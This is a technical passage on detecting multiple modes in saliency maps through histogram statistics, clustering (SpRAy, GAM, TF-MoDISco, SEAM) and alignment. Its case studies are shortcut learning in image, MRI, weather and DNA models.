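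To compute it, one sorts the impacts into bins and uses the share $p_b$ of samples in each bin:

$$H = -\sum_b p_b \log_2 p_b$$

The table compares it with the variance, using ten bins. The last column gives another measure, the bimodality coefficient.

| Impacts between 0 and 1 | Variance | Entropy (bits) | Bimodality coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bell curve around 0.5, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.1 | 0.33 |
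| Even spread | 0.083 | 3.32 | 0.56 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

The variance is largest when half of the samples are at each end of the range. But the entropy is then only 1 bit, less than half that of a single bell curve, because only two bins contain samples. Entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the bins are. Without scatter, features 1, 2 and 4 of the example all have an entropy of 0.97 bits, although the variance of feature 4 is almost three times that of the other two. In the display, where squares shrink as the entropy grows, a byte with two sharp peaks could get a larger square than one with a single broad peak. An analyst who opens the histograms of the smallest squares could then miss the byte with two peaks.

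The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, has a different weakness in that it would miss a small group of samples in which the model does not use an otherwise important feature. If a share $\pi$ of the samples has an impact of 1 and the rest have zero, the coefficient is $1 - \pi$. It is therefore high for a rare mode, 0.99 when $\pi$ is 1%, but only 0.01 when $\pi$ is 99%.

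The bimodality coefficient looks for two peaks more directly:

$$b = \frac{\gamma^2 + 1}{\kappa}$$

The bimodality coefficient is $b = (\gamma^2 + 1)/\kappa$. The skewness $\gamma$ measures how lopsided a distribution is. The kurtosis $\kappa$ is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, and equals 3 for a normal distribution. Two separate groups with little in between have a low kurtosis for their skewness, which makes $b$ large. Analysts usually take a $b$ above 5/9, the value for a uniform distribution, as a sign of two peaks.

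This rule gives both false positives and false negatives. The squares of normally distributed numbers have a single peak at zero and a long tail, but their coefficient is 0.6. Unsigned saliency scores can easily have this shape. Conversely, two equally large bell curves whose means are three standard deviations apart have two visible peaks but a coefficient of only 0.49. The means have to be about 3.7 standard deviations apart to pass the threshold. A feature with an impact of 0.9 in 1% of the packets, and only scatter with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the others, has a coefficient of only 0.44.

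The dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan published in 1985, makes fewer assumptions about shape. It uses the cumulative curve, which gives the share of samples below each value. For a distribution with one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The test finds the closest curve of this form to the data's curve and measures the largest vertical gap between the two, called the dip. It then compares this dip with those from random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution. A dip larger than almost all of these is evidence of at least two peaks.

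Two equal spikes have a dip of 0.25, the highest possible. In the six-feature example without scatter, the dip is 0.2 for feature 4 and 0.1 for feature 3, and an analyst with a few hundred packets would detect both. But for a mode that contains 1% of the samples, the dip is at most 0.005, and 1,000 samples from a uniform distribution usually have a larger dip by chance. Rounding the impacts can cause false alarms, because the gaps it leaves between values look like gaps between peaks. Testing 1,500 bytes at the usual 5% level could also flag up to about 75 by chance, so an analyst needs a stricter threshold.

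A density curve with a suitable bandwidth shows how many peaks there are and where, which the test doesn't. Arias-Castro and colleagues mention that some statisticians choose the bandwidth by testing which peaks are significant. One such approach, Bernard Silverman's, increases the bandwidth until only one peak remains. If this takes an unusually large bandwidth, the distribution probably has more than one peak.

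All of these measures, like the histogram filter, treat each feature separately, so they can miss modes that differ by small amounts across many bytes.

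## Clustering the maps before averaging them

Comparing whole maps can separate modes that differ only a little in each of many features. In the earlier example, two equally common modes differ by one standard deviation at each of 100 independent bytes. The best cut at any one byte puts 31% of packets in the wrong group, while assigning each packet to the nearer mode map would misplace fewer than one in a million.

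Nobody knows the mode maps beforehand, so a clustering method must use the distances between samples. In this example, the squared distance between two packets averages 200 within a mode and 300 across modes, in units of the variance. These values vary by about 30 to 40, so the distance for a single pair can be misleading, but each packet belongs to many pairs and the method can use them all.

The best-known method, k-means, starts with $K$ guesses for the mode maps. It assigns every sample to the nearest guess, replaces each guess with the mean of its samples, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Each round reduces the variance within the groups and, because the total variance is fixed, increases the variance between them.

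With three groups and a reasonable start, k-means recovers all three modes of the six-feature example at once, whereas the histogram filter needed two selections. The analyst then averages each group separately. K-means can separate the modes because even the closest pair, B and C, are 1.27 apart, while two packets of the same mode are typically 0.35 apart if each feature has a standard deviation of 0.1.

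### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues found their four groups of horse maps with a procedure they named Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). They compute an LRP map for every photograph of a class and shrink it to a 20 × 20 grid by adding up the scores in each cell. The shrinking makes all maps the same size, speeds up the later steps, and makes small shifts of a pattern matter less.

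They then build a graph with one node per map and link each map to its $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of maps (about 7 for 1,000). Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 otherwise. These values form a matrix $W$, and a diagonal matrix $D$ holds the number of links of each map. Their difference $L = D - W$, the graph Laplacian, has a useful property. If one gives every map $i$ a number $v_i$, then

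$$v^{T}Lv = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2$$

This sum is zero only if linked maps always have the same number. In a graph of three unconnected pieces, each piece can have its own number, so $L$ has three eigenvalues equal to zero. A few links between the pieces turn some of these zeros into small positive values. The number of groups can therefore be estimated by sorting the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and counting those before the first large jump, called the eigengap.

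We take ten packets from the six-feature example, four each from modes A and B and two from mode C, and link every packet to all the others in its mode. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 0, 2 and then 4 six times. Adding one link between a mode B packet and a mode C packet changes the smallest four to 0, 0, 0.49 and 2.43, so the jump still comes after the third eigenvalue.

Lapuschkin and colleagues rescale $L$ to compare classes of different sizes. The eigenvectors of the smallest eigenvalues give each map a short list of coordinates, and a method such as k-means clusters the maps by these coordinates. An analyst then inspects the photographs and maps in each group, often using t-SNE, which places similar samples close together in a two-dimensional plot.

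A mode needs more than $k$ members to form a separate piece of the graph, because the members of a smaller group must take some of their $k$ neighbours from outside it. Among 1,000 maps, a mode with 1% of the samples has ten members. If $k$ is below ten and these maps resemble one another more than any others, the mode can form a separate piece, even though the dip test would miss it.

### Source tags and blue borders

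Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds statistics about small image patches into a linear model. Both classifiers recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

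The Fisher vector classifier's horse maps had eigengaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. One of the four groups highlighted a horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other equipment from riding competitions, and the remaining two highlighted the watermark, a source tag at the bottom of photographs from one online picture collection. The network's maps formed a single group, and so did the photographs when the researchers clustered them directly.

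They tested the tag's effect by editing photographs. When they removed it from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added it to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse. Its recall on test photographs of horses was also considerably higher when the tag was present.

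The ordinary average of the horse maps is brightest along the bottom and in the bottom left corner, so averaging weakened the tag's signal but did not erase it. Someone who already knew about the tag, as the researchers did from looking at single maps, could find it in the average. But the average does not show that the tag and the hurdles were decisive in different photographs.

The aeroplane class was a harder test because nobody knew of a shortcut in it, even though the researchers had looked through maps of all 20 classes by hand. With SpRAy, they found a small group of aeroplane photographs in which the neural network relied on the top and bottom borders. The network needs square inputs, so they had padded each photograph by repeating its outermost pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips.

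They then made the photographs square in five other ways, such as cropping them or filling the strips with a mirror image, a plain colour or random noise. All five lowered the average aeroplane score of aeroplane photographs, noise the most and sky blue the least. In photographs of other objects, sky-blue strips raised the aeroplane score, and did so more at the top and bottom than at the sides. The network therefore used the border but did not mainly depend on it.

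The eigengap can also miss patterns. The Fisher vector classifier tended to recognise aeroplanes by plain background in the top left of the picture. This strategy was visible in the t-SNE plot but much less so in the eigenvalues.

### Ranking a thousand classes

The much larger ImageNet collection has 1,000 classes, too many for an analyst to compare their eigenvalues one by one. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore give each class a separability score. They cluster the class's maps, find the directions that best separate the groups relative to the scatter within them, and measure that separation. They average the result over clusterings with different numbers of groups, so the score does not depend on a single choice of $K$.

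Laptops had a very high score because many photographs were near-copies of the same picture. Further inspection found a group of garbage truck photographs with the same watermark, and a group showing stoles (a kind of shawl) on mannequins, where the model relied on the mannequins' heads.

To test the ranking, Anders and colleagues looked by hand for shortcuts in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Within the top 20, classes with a shortcut tended to score higher than classes without one. In the other two sets, the order was close to random, and even the lowest-scoring classes contained a few shortcuts. The test depends on the researchers' judgement of what counts as a shortcut.

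A distinct group can also be harmless. Of the 32 groups for swimming trunks, the two that contributed most to the score contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. The third-largest contributor contained pictures of men's upper bodies.

Their most informative experiment used handwritten digits with a shortcut they had planted. They made ten versions of the training data, each with 20% of the images of one digit coloured and all other images left white. They trained one network on each version, then coloured every image in the validation set. A network that had learned the shortcut would mistake other digits for the one that had been coloured in training.

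This happened for 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, where accuracy fell below 30% and the maps split clearly into coloured and white samples. The networks for 2 and 4 had barely learned the colour, and their separability scores were close to zero. Clustering failed in two other cases. The network for 8 often mistook coloured digits for an 8, but its separability score was also close to zero, so clustering missed a shortcut that the model used. For 1, the maps split clearly although the network made comparatively few such mistakes. A solid colour in a fifth of the samples should be easy to detect, so clustering probably misses real shortcuts more often.

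### Comparing rankings instead of scores

Global Attribution Mapping (GAM), a method for tabular data from Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, compares the order in which two maps rank the features. It first takes absolute values and divides each map by its sum. For two such maps $p$ and $q$, the distance adds a penalty for every pair of features that they rank in opposite order:

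$$d(p,q) = \sum_{i<j} w_i\,w_j\,\mathbb{1}[\,i \text{ and } j \text{ in opposite order}\,], \qquad w_i = p_i\,q_i$$

GAM then groups the maps with K-medoids, which works like k-means but represents each group by its medoid, so every group's explanation is the map of a real sample. To choose $K$, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest the silhouette score, which compares a sample's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group.

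One test of GAM used artificial data with two features. Feature A alone was informative in half of the samples, and feature B alone in the other half. The maps came from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near one sample. GAM put 953 of the 2,000 test samples in a cluster whose medoid gave A a weight of 0.93 and B a weight of 0.07. It put the other 1,047 in a cluster whose medoid gave A 0.05 and B 0.95. When A was the informative feature in 75% of the samples, GAM assigned 72% to the cluster where A had the larger weight.

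However, this distance can be smaller between very different maps than between nearly identical ones. The maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) have nothing in common, but their distance is zero because both weights contain a factor of zero. The distance between the two medoids above is only 0.003, while the distance between the nearly identical maps (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) is 0.062, or 20 times as much. In the six-feature example, the distance between any two modes is zero because the only features they share, 4 and 5, have the same order in all of them.

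GAM worked on the artificial data because the uninformative feature still received a few per cent of the impact, but maps with many exact zeros could end up in one group however different they are. Ibrahim and colleagues also offer a distance based on Spearman's rank correlation, but it is weighted by the same products. Taking absolute values also prevents GAM from separating modes that differ only in sign.

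The groups also depend on the saliency method. When Ibrahim and colleagues replaced LIME with integrated gradients on the balanced artificial data, they got groups of 610 and 1,390 members rather than two equal groups. The sizes also varied greatly with the neutral input chosen for integrated gradients. On real mushroom data, GAM returned three groups for each saliency method. With DeepLIFT, the three groups shared on average eight of their ten most important features, so splitting the samples added little there.

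Two user studies tested whether people can use the results. In the first, 55 online workers saw a bar chart from a credit model with ten features, three of them random noise, and had to remove the three least important. They chose the noise features in 94% of cases. In the second, 55 credit-modelling practitioners compared GAM with an older method that picks a varied set of single-sample explanations. Their answers split almost equally between GAM, the older method and no preference. Neither study tested what clustering adds, and in the first, an ordinary average should also rank pure noise last.

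### Finding a model's mistakes

Clusters can also show where a model makes mistakes. In *Reliability Scores from Saliency Map Clusters for Improved Image-based Harvest-Readiness Prediction*, Kierdorf and Roscher (2023) trained a network to predict from a photograph whether a cauliflower would be ready for harvest within three days. The task is difficult because leaves usually cover the head. They computed Grad-CAM maps for 196 validation images, reduced each map from 65,536 values to 50, and sorted the maps into eight groups by spectral clustering. They chose eight because it separated right from wrong predictions well and left enough images in each group.

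One group contained more than 70% of all the errors, and about 95% of its predictions were wrong. In most of the other groups, fewer than 20% of the predictions were wrong. The researchers then assigned each of the 194 test images to the group of its nearest neighbours. The same group contained 80% of the test errors, so the pattern was not limited to the validation images. Reversing every prediction in that group raised the test accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1%.

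This result is surprisingly good. The errors in the group were split equally between plants wrongly called ready and plants wrongly called not ready, and it is hard to see how a network could be wrong 95% of the time in both directions. One possible explanation, which is an inference, is that the maps were computed for the true class. A Grad-CAM map explains a single class, and Kierdorf and Roscher write only of "the class of interest". If that was the true class, a misclassified image would tend to get a nearly empty map, because the network found little evidence for that class. The group would then identify errors only because the maps were made using the correct labels, which a farmer would not have.

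Kierdorf and Roscher also clustered maps made by covering small patches of each image and recording how the score changed. With these maps, the errors were spread across all eight clusters, making up 10% to 30% of each. The usefulness of the clusters therefore depended on the saliency method.

### Brain scans of Alzheimer's patients

Two recent studies applied SpRAy to networks that distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people using brain scans. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) examined skull-stripping, a common preparation step in which software removes everything except the brain from the scan, leaving an artificial sharp edge around it. They suspected that networks rely more on this edge and on the brain's volume than on its tissue.

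They trained networks on eight versions of 1,980 scans, with or without the skull, and either in greyscale or converted to black and white at one of three brightness thresholds. With the skull removed, accuracy was 81.6% for greyscale scans and between 78.1% and 81.6% for black-and-white ones, so the networks did almost as well without tissue contrast. Accuracy was only 71.1% for greyscale scans with the skull.

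Each version had its own networks, so this shows what a network can learn from outlines, but the greyscale network may have used other information. On scans from two Austrian studies, the greyscale network still reached 72.9%, while two of the three kinds of black-and-white network fell to 58.5% and 52.2%, close to guessing. This suggests that the greyscale network did use more than outlines.

Clustering had a smaller part in the study. The groups of maps matched the split between patients and healthy people in only one of the three setups compared in detail, the one with the skull left in and the highest threshold. One group of maps from that setup highlighted parts of the skull, which the researchers had not expected to matter for diagnosing Alzheimer's. Repeated scans may also have affected the groups, because the 990 scans of patients came from only 159 people and maps of the same brain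 probably resemble one another. A small group could therefore consist of maps from just a few people.

The other study by Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), used 452 scans of R2\*, which rises with the iron content of the brain's grey matter. One network received the full scans and reached 64.2% accuracy. Another received skull-stripped scans and reached 77.0%. A third received the full scans, with an extra training goal that rewarded it for relying on the brain, and reached 75.9%. The researchers clustered each network's maps twice, first as they were and then after warping every brain to a standard shape.

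Warping the maps changed the groups. For the network with skull-stripped scans, previously separate groups merged, so their separation had probably reflected differences in the position and shape of the brains. Only the third network's warped maps formed groups that matched the diagnosis. One group contained only patients, another contained mostly healthy people, and a third contained both.

Tinauer and colleagues take this match as a sign that the extra training goal led to more meaningful patterns. But groups that match the diagnosis show only that patients' maps differ from healthy people's, which averaging each class separately could also show. Finding modes within the patients' maps would require clustering those maps alone.

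### Groups with a readable description

After clustering, someone still has to work out what the samples in a group have in common. Another approach splits the samples by rules about their inputs, so the rules describe each group. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* introduces GADGET, which does this by growing a small decision tree. It tries rules of the form "feature $j$ is below $t$", measures how much the effects vary from sample to sample within each of the two groups, and keeps the rule that reduces this variation most. It then repeats this within each group. The average effects in the final groups are called regional effects.

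In the simulation where the slope of $X_2$ is −6 for negative $X_3$ and +6 otherwise, the slopes have a mean of zero and a variance of 36. Splitting the samples by the rule "$X_3$ is below 0" reduces the variance to zero in both groups, and each group's averaged curve shows its true slope. For the bicycle rentals, the rule would be whether the day is a working day. A rule also assigns new samples to a group without computing their maps.

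The approach requires features that are meaningful on their own. It suits tabular data, such as concrete mixes and packet headers, better than photographs, where a rule about the brightness of pixel (50, 80) would not help a reader. Even in tabular data, a mode may depend on a combination of features that no short rule can describe.

One can also cluster first and look for rules afterwards. *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (2024) rates rules by coverage, separation error and conciseness. Coverage is the share of a cluster's points that satisfy the rule. Separation error reflects how many points from other clusters satisfy it. In the paper's example, 20 points from outside a 373-point cluster also satisfy that cluster's rule. Conciseness is one divided by the number of conditions in the rule. For the ICQ packets, a rule such as "the protocol is UDP" with high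 coverage and low separation error would support the guess that the two protocols cause the modes.

### When the groups are not modes

Clustering methods return groups even if the data have none. Suppose 1,000 maps contain only independent noise in 100 features. With $K = 2$, k-means will still divide them into two groups with different means. But the division accounts for less than 2% of the total variance, compared with 20% for the two modes at the start of this section. Running the same procedure on artificial maps without modes therefore gives a useful baseline.

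The artificial maps should resemble the real ones in other respects. One option is to draw them from a single multivariate bell curve with the same mean and covariance as the real maps. Another is to shuffle each column of the table of maps separately, which keeps the distribution of each feature's impacts but breaks the connections between features. In the six-feature example, features 1 to 4 each have two possible values, so shuffling produces up to 16 groups where the real packets form three. The comparison then shows that certain impacts occur together, but not whether gaps exist.

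Maps can also change gradually from one pattern to another. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained 10,000 simple classifiers to tell tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, and varied how strongly the training penalised large weights. Models with strong and weak penalties differed by only 0.21 percentage points in accuracy, but they ranked different genes highest. With strong penalties, HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of 100 random splits of the data, and with weak penalties it was in none.

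In between, the explanations changed gradually, so Bensmail writes of "regimes" rather than clusters and defines them by the penalty. A clustering method would have drawn a border somewhere in the transition. It could also divide samples of one class this way, for example if El Niño events range continuously from eastern to central.

Bensmail also proposes a check that needs no clustering. It compares the top features of an average with those of each model and counts how many they share in the closest model. For averages over typical ranges of the penalty, the closest model shared 41 of the 50 reported genes. In a reconstruction of a published study with 20 retrained models, the closest shared only 23.

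The check also works for samples. The three highest features in the mean of the six-feature example are 1, 2 and 5, but no packet has more than two of these among its own top three. The mean map of mode A passes the check completely. An analyst could use this count to decide whether an average needs splitting.

The number of groups that appear also depends on the method. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with four bell curves whose centres are 2 units apart. With a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.4, the eigengap clearly indicates four groups. At 0.8, the eigengap disappears, even though neighbouring centres are still 2.5 standard deviations apart.

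Scaling the maps can change which samples are grouped together. Suppose three samples have the maps (0.3, 0.1), (0.9, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.3). The first two have the same shape but are 0.63 apart in Euclidean distance, while the first and third are 0.28 apart. Clustering would therefore group the two weak maps, even though their features rank in opposite order. Dividing each map by its sum makes the first two identical. One can cluster the rescaled maps to compare their shapes, then average the original maps in each group so that the group means still account for the average output.

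Even a clear group of maps may reflect how the pictures are arranged. The classifier relied on the same source tag in two groups of horse maps, which separated because one came from portrait photographs and the other from landscape ones. The D-RISE maps of left- and right-facing animals split for a similar reason. When a small pattern appears in two places that don't overlap, the maps are as far apart as if the model had used two unrelated features. A coarser grid helps with small shifts but also merges patterns that lie close together.

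### Checking a group

A simple precaution is to repeat the clustering with other settings. Lapuschkin and colleagues obtained similar groups with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 cells, and also when they weighted the links by distance. One can also cluster two random halves of the samples separately and compare the results, since groups that come from chance will usually not reappear. Stability is weaker evidence that the border between two groups is real, because the clustering may cut a long cloud of maps without any gap across the middle every time. It also doesn't rule out groups that reflect image layout, since portrait and landscape photographs will separate in every run.

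Changing the suspected feature gives stronger evidence, as with the source tag and the blue borders. To test the grouping as well as the feature, the feature has to be changed in samples from every group. If the modes in the six-feature example are real, neutralising field 1 should lower the class score by about 0.9 in the packets of mode A and leave the scores of the other packets almost unchanged. A similar drop in all three groups would mean that the model relies on field 1 throughout the class and the clusters differ for some other reason.

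## Aligning the maps, or counting parts and concepts instead of pixels

Clustering can split the maps of a class by where a pattern lies, as it did with portrait and landscape photographs of horses. Such groups disappear if each map entry has the same meaning in every sample. Researchers can achieve this by moving the maps into a common layout before averaging, or by replacing the pixels with units that don't depend on position, such as named object parts or patterns the network has learned.

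### Moving the maps into place

Brain researchers align scans by registration, in which software deforms each scan to fit a standard template. In their study of iron in the brain, Tinauer and colleagues gave the network the undeformed scans and warped only the saliency maps. For the network with the extra training goal, the warped maps of the patients-only group had more relevance in the right basal ganglia (clusters of neurons deep in the brain) than in the left. In the group of mostly healthy people, relevance was equal on both sides.

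Tinauer and colleagues warn that warping may also obscure features tied to position. If a network recognises patients partly by brain size, stretching every map to the same shape removes the evidence of this.

In *Canonical Saliency Maps*, John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021) align faces by fitting a three-dimensional face model to each photograph. The model links every point of the face to the same point on a standard, front-facing face. They then hide small patches of the photograph, record how much the network's confidence falls, and enter each drop at the matching point of the standard face. The average over many photographs shows which parts of the face the network relies on overall. Networks that classify gender relied on eye make-up, which they trace to training on photographs of celebrities.

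The pattern was visible after 100 random photographs, and the average hardly changed beyond 1,000. John and colleagues take this as a sign that face networks consistently rely on a few features. However, an average that mixes several modes stabilizes just as reliably.

Warping a map also changes the areas of its regions. Suppose each pixel in a three-pixel region has an impact of 0.3, and the warp stretches the region to six pixels. Copying the values raises the total from 0.9 to 1.8, so the aligned average no longer adds up to the average class score. Halving the values keeps the total but makes the region look fainter. John and colleagues had a similar problem because the points of their face model are unevenly spaced in a flat picture. The nose, which has few points, stood out only after they divided each pixel's value by the number of patches that had covered it.

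Weather systems need simpler alignment, because one can centre the maps on them, as in the storm studies. Radke, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining neural networks for detection of tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers*, examined networks that label every point of a global weather map as part of a cyclone, part of an atmospheric river (a long, narrow band of moist air) or neither. LRP explains one output at a time, but a river typically covers more than 5,000 points, each with its own output. They therefore added up the LRP maps of all its points. A single backward pass can compute this sum in about 0.1 seconds instead of eight minutes.

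Positive and negative relevance can cancel in this sum even before averaging over rivers. In one example, the moist band counted as evidence for a river at points on or near the band, but as evidence against one at points farther away. Radke and colleagues split the positive and negative relevance into separate maps to show both.

To describe the network's general behaviour, Radke and colleagues centred the saliency maps for atmospheric moisture on each detected system and averaged them. The average for cyclones was a round spot. Atmospheric rivers run from southwest to northeast in the Northern Hemisphere and from northwest to southeast in the Southern, so their average over both hemispheres was a cross, a shape that no single river has. They therefore averaged only the northern rivers. Flipping the southern maps north to south before averaging should also have worked.

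The cross appeared even though every river was centred. Centring removes the blur caused by differences in position, but not the maps' other differences. In the six-feature example, the packets share coordinates from the start, but averaging them still causes cancellation and dilution.

The same study shows how a saliency method can produce false modes. Radke and colleagues plotted how moist the air was at the points with high relevance for rivers, and found two peaks with a gap near the global average. But they had scaled the inputs so that this average became zero, and their version of LRP gives no relevance to an input of zero. After they added 10 to all scaled inputs and retrained the network, a peak appeared where the gap had been. The network detected rivers about as well as before, so the two peaks came from the saliency method and the scaling.

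### Motifs that can lie anywhere in a DNA sequence

Nearby stretches of DNA regulate how active a gene is. They contain motifs, short patterns of the letters A, C, G and T that particular proteins bind to. Neural networks can predict a sequence's activity from its letters, and a saliency map then scores each letter. A motif can work at many positions, so an ordinary average of the maps blurs it, and there is no single point on which to centre each map.

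*Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that aligns short pieces of the maps instead. The method slides a window along each sequence, adds up the scores inside it, and compares the sums with those expected from noise, for example from shuffled sequences. By default, it keeps between 3% and 20% of the windows. It cuts out the strongest one with some letters on either side to form a piece called a seqlet, discards windows that overlap this piece by more than half, and repeats with the rest.

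To compare two seqlets, the program slides one along the other, also tries it in reverse because DNA has two strands, and keeps the best match. It measures similarity by

$$J(v,w) = \frac{\sum_i s_i \min(|v_i|,|w_i|)}{\sum_i \max(|v_i|,|w_i|)}$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the two scores have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs. Shrikumar and colleagues chose this measure because a single large score can dominate a correlation. Their example compares (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1) with two other maps. One has the 4 but zeros elsewhere, and the other has everything except the 4. The correlation favours the first, by 0.98 to 0.87, although it matches at only one position. The new measure gives 4/11 for the first and 7/11 for the second.

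Unlike the rank distance in GAM, the measure also accounts for sign. In the six-feature example, the similarity is −0.1 between modes A and B and 0.33 between B and C.

The program then clusters the seqlets. To average each cluster, it starts with the strongest seqlet and adds the others one by one, each in the position where it fits best. The result is one motif per cluster, with little blur.

The program then checks these averages for interference. For every motif with more than 30 seqlets, it tries to split the cluster in two and averages each part. If the two averages have a correlation below 0.8, it keeps them apart and repeats the test on each. This gives the analyst a rule for when to stop splitting, which the histogram filter lacks, although the threshold of 0.8 is a matter of judgement. Rare motifs can still get lost, because the program dissolves clusters with fewer than 30 seqlets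 and moves each of their seqlets to the most similar remaining motif, if it is similar enough.

Shrikumar and colleagues describe the algorithm but do not measure how accurately it recovers known motifs. They do report that clustering the seqlets a second time, after the program had adjusted their ends, made the motifs better and more stable.

Researchers still use the approach in simplified forms. *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* pools the seqlets of two networks, clusters them by motif, and tests which clusters contain unusually many seqlets from one of the networks. This compares the networks without averaging their maps.

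### Grouping the maps of mutated sequences

Cutting out seqlets discards the arrangement of the motifs. Two motifs may work only when they are close together, and a list of average motifs doesn't show this. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues keep the maps whole in *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning* (2025). They argue that sequences from different parts of the genome cannot be aligned meaningfully, so their method, SEAM, creates sequences that are aligned from the start.

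SEAM takes one natural sequence and makes many copies, usually 100,000, changing each letter at random with a probability of 10%. It computes a saliency map for every copy, clusters the maps, and averages each cluster. Because all the copies come from the same sequence, position 50 is the same place in every map. However, the clusters describe variants of one sequence, not a natural class.

An average over all the copies would dilute the motifs. A motif of seven letters survives intact in only 48% of the copies, because 0.9 to the power of seven is 0.48, so if any change disables it, it appears at about half strength. A new motif that requires one particular change can occur in about 3,300 copies, and one that requires two in about 110. These shares depend on the chosen mutation rate, so the analyst can make rare patterns more common.

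SEAM also shows what the copies in a cluster have in common by measuring the entropy of the four letters at each position within the cluster. If a position doesn't affect which copies belong to the cluster, its entropy stays at the value for the whole library, about 0.63 bits. The entropy is near zero where copies must have the same letter to belong, and above 0.63 where a changed letter put them in the cluster.

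In one cluster for a fruit fly sequence, a single change turned a binding site for an activating protein into one for a repressor, and the predicted activity dropped sharply. In another cluster, two changes moved the activating site three letters to the right, with little effect on the predicted activity. In a map averaged over all copies, the original and shifted sites would overlap.

The human gene PIK3R3 gave the clearest example of an interaction. Two changes together created a new motif and reversed the direction in which the network predicted that cells would read the DNA. Seitz and colleagues found that either change alone hardly affected the map or the predicted activity. An experiment in cells would still have to confirm this prediction.

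Some of the relevance stayed nearly constant across the clusters. Seitz and colleagues call it the background and subtract it, which makes the motifs stand out more. In the six-feature example, feature 5 is such a background, with a value of 0.3 in every mode. For promoters (the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene starts), the background was very similar in networks trained on two different kinds of measurement, so it is unlikely to be an error of one experiment, but its biological origin is uncertain.

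SEAM doesn't need a network if enough variants have been measured. Seitz and colleagues applied it to data on how strongly the protein ZFP187 binds to every possible eight-letter sequence, and it recovered the main and secondary binding motifs, both already known. For another protein, Hnf4a, the maps formed a continuous range, so the clusters are not always separate modes. Several of the analyses used 200 clusters.

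### Counting named parts

In photographs, a second model can identify what the pixels show. Hinns and Martens combine such a model with saliency maps in their Segment Attribution Tables. They give a segmentation model 12 names of parts, such as "eyes" or "mane", which ChatGPT proposed and they edited. The model marks each part it finds in a photograph. They then average the saliency scores over the pixels of each part, take the absolute value, and rank the parts. The position of an eye in the photograph therefore doesn't affect which part its scores are assigned to.

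Hinns and Martens take the absolute value after combining the values within a part, so mixed signs there cancel, as intended. Opposite signs in different photographs don't cancel, so a part that counts for the class in some photographs and against it in others can rank high. The table doesn't show which way a part counts.

A part may be missing from a photograph. One can average only over the photographs in which the model found it, or count it as zero, or last in the ranking, everywhere else. These are four of the 12 parts for 100 photographs of zebras, where a rank of 1 is best:

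| Part | Photographs with the part | Mean rank where found | Mean rank if missing counts as last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooves | 32 | 2.56 | 7.02 |
| Eyes | 60 | 2.75 | 5.32 |
| Ears | 71 | 3.21 | 4.75 |
| Stripes | 85 | 5.84 | 6.26 |

Hooves have the best average rank of the 12 parts if only the photographs where they are found count, but only the ninth best if a missing part counts as last. The second average dilutes them in the same way that feature 3 was diluted in the packets. The first avoids this but should be reported with the number of photographs it is based on, which Hinns and Martens provide. Ranks also mean less when few parts are found. The segmentation model marked about six of the 12 on average, and ranking third of four is less impressive than ranking third of 12.

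Hinns and Martens tested the tables on a network that distinguishes horses from zebras. They put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra photographs in the training data, then computed tables for test photographs that all had the watermark. With watermarks on 10% of the training zebras, the mark had a mean rank of 9.7 among the 12 parts. At 15% its mean rank was 5.0, and at 25% it was 2.3, ahead of the eyes. At that point, adding watermarks to the test photographs changed the accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points, so the tables revealed the shortcut before it had much effect on accuracy.

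This task is easier than finding the source tag in the horse photographs. Every test photograph contained the watermark, so the test did not involve a rare mode, and "watermark" was on the list of parts. To include the blue borders of the aeroplane photographs on such a list, someone would already have to suspect them.

A second test used photographs of six activities, each nearly always shown in the same setting in the training data, such as rock walls for climbing. Hinns and Martens compared a network trained on these photographs with one also trained on photographs from other settings. For the three activities they show, the person ranked higher in the second network, and the settings generally mattered less. Even so, the person was the most influential part in only one of the six tables.

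The results depend on the segmentation model. It marked a body in only 20 of the 100 zebra photographs, although the body is presumably visible in most of them. Hinns and Martens list its weaknesses as wrong names, missed objects, and parts marked too large or too small. They also widened each marked area by two pixels, because the saliency was often highest at its edge.

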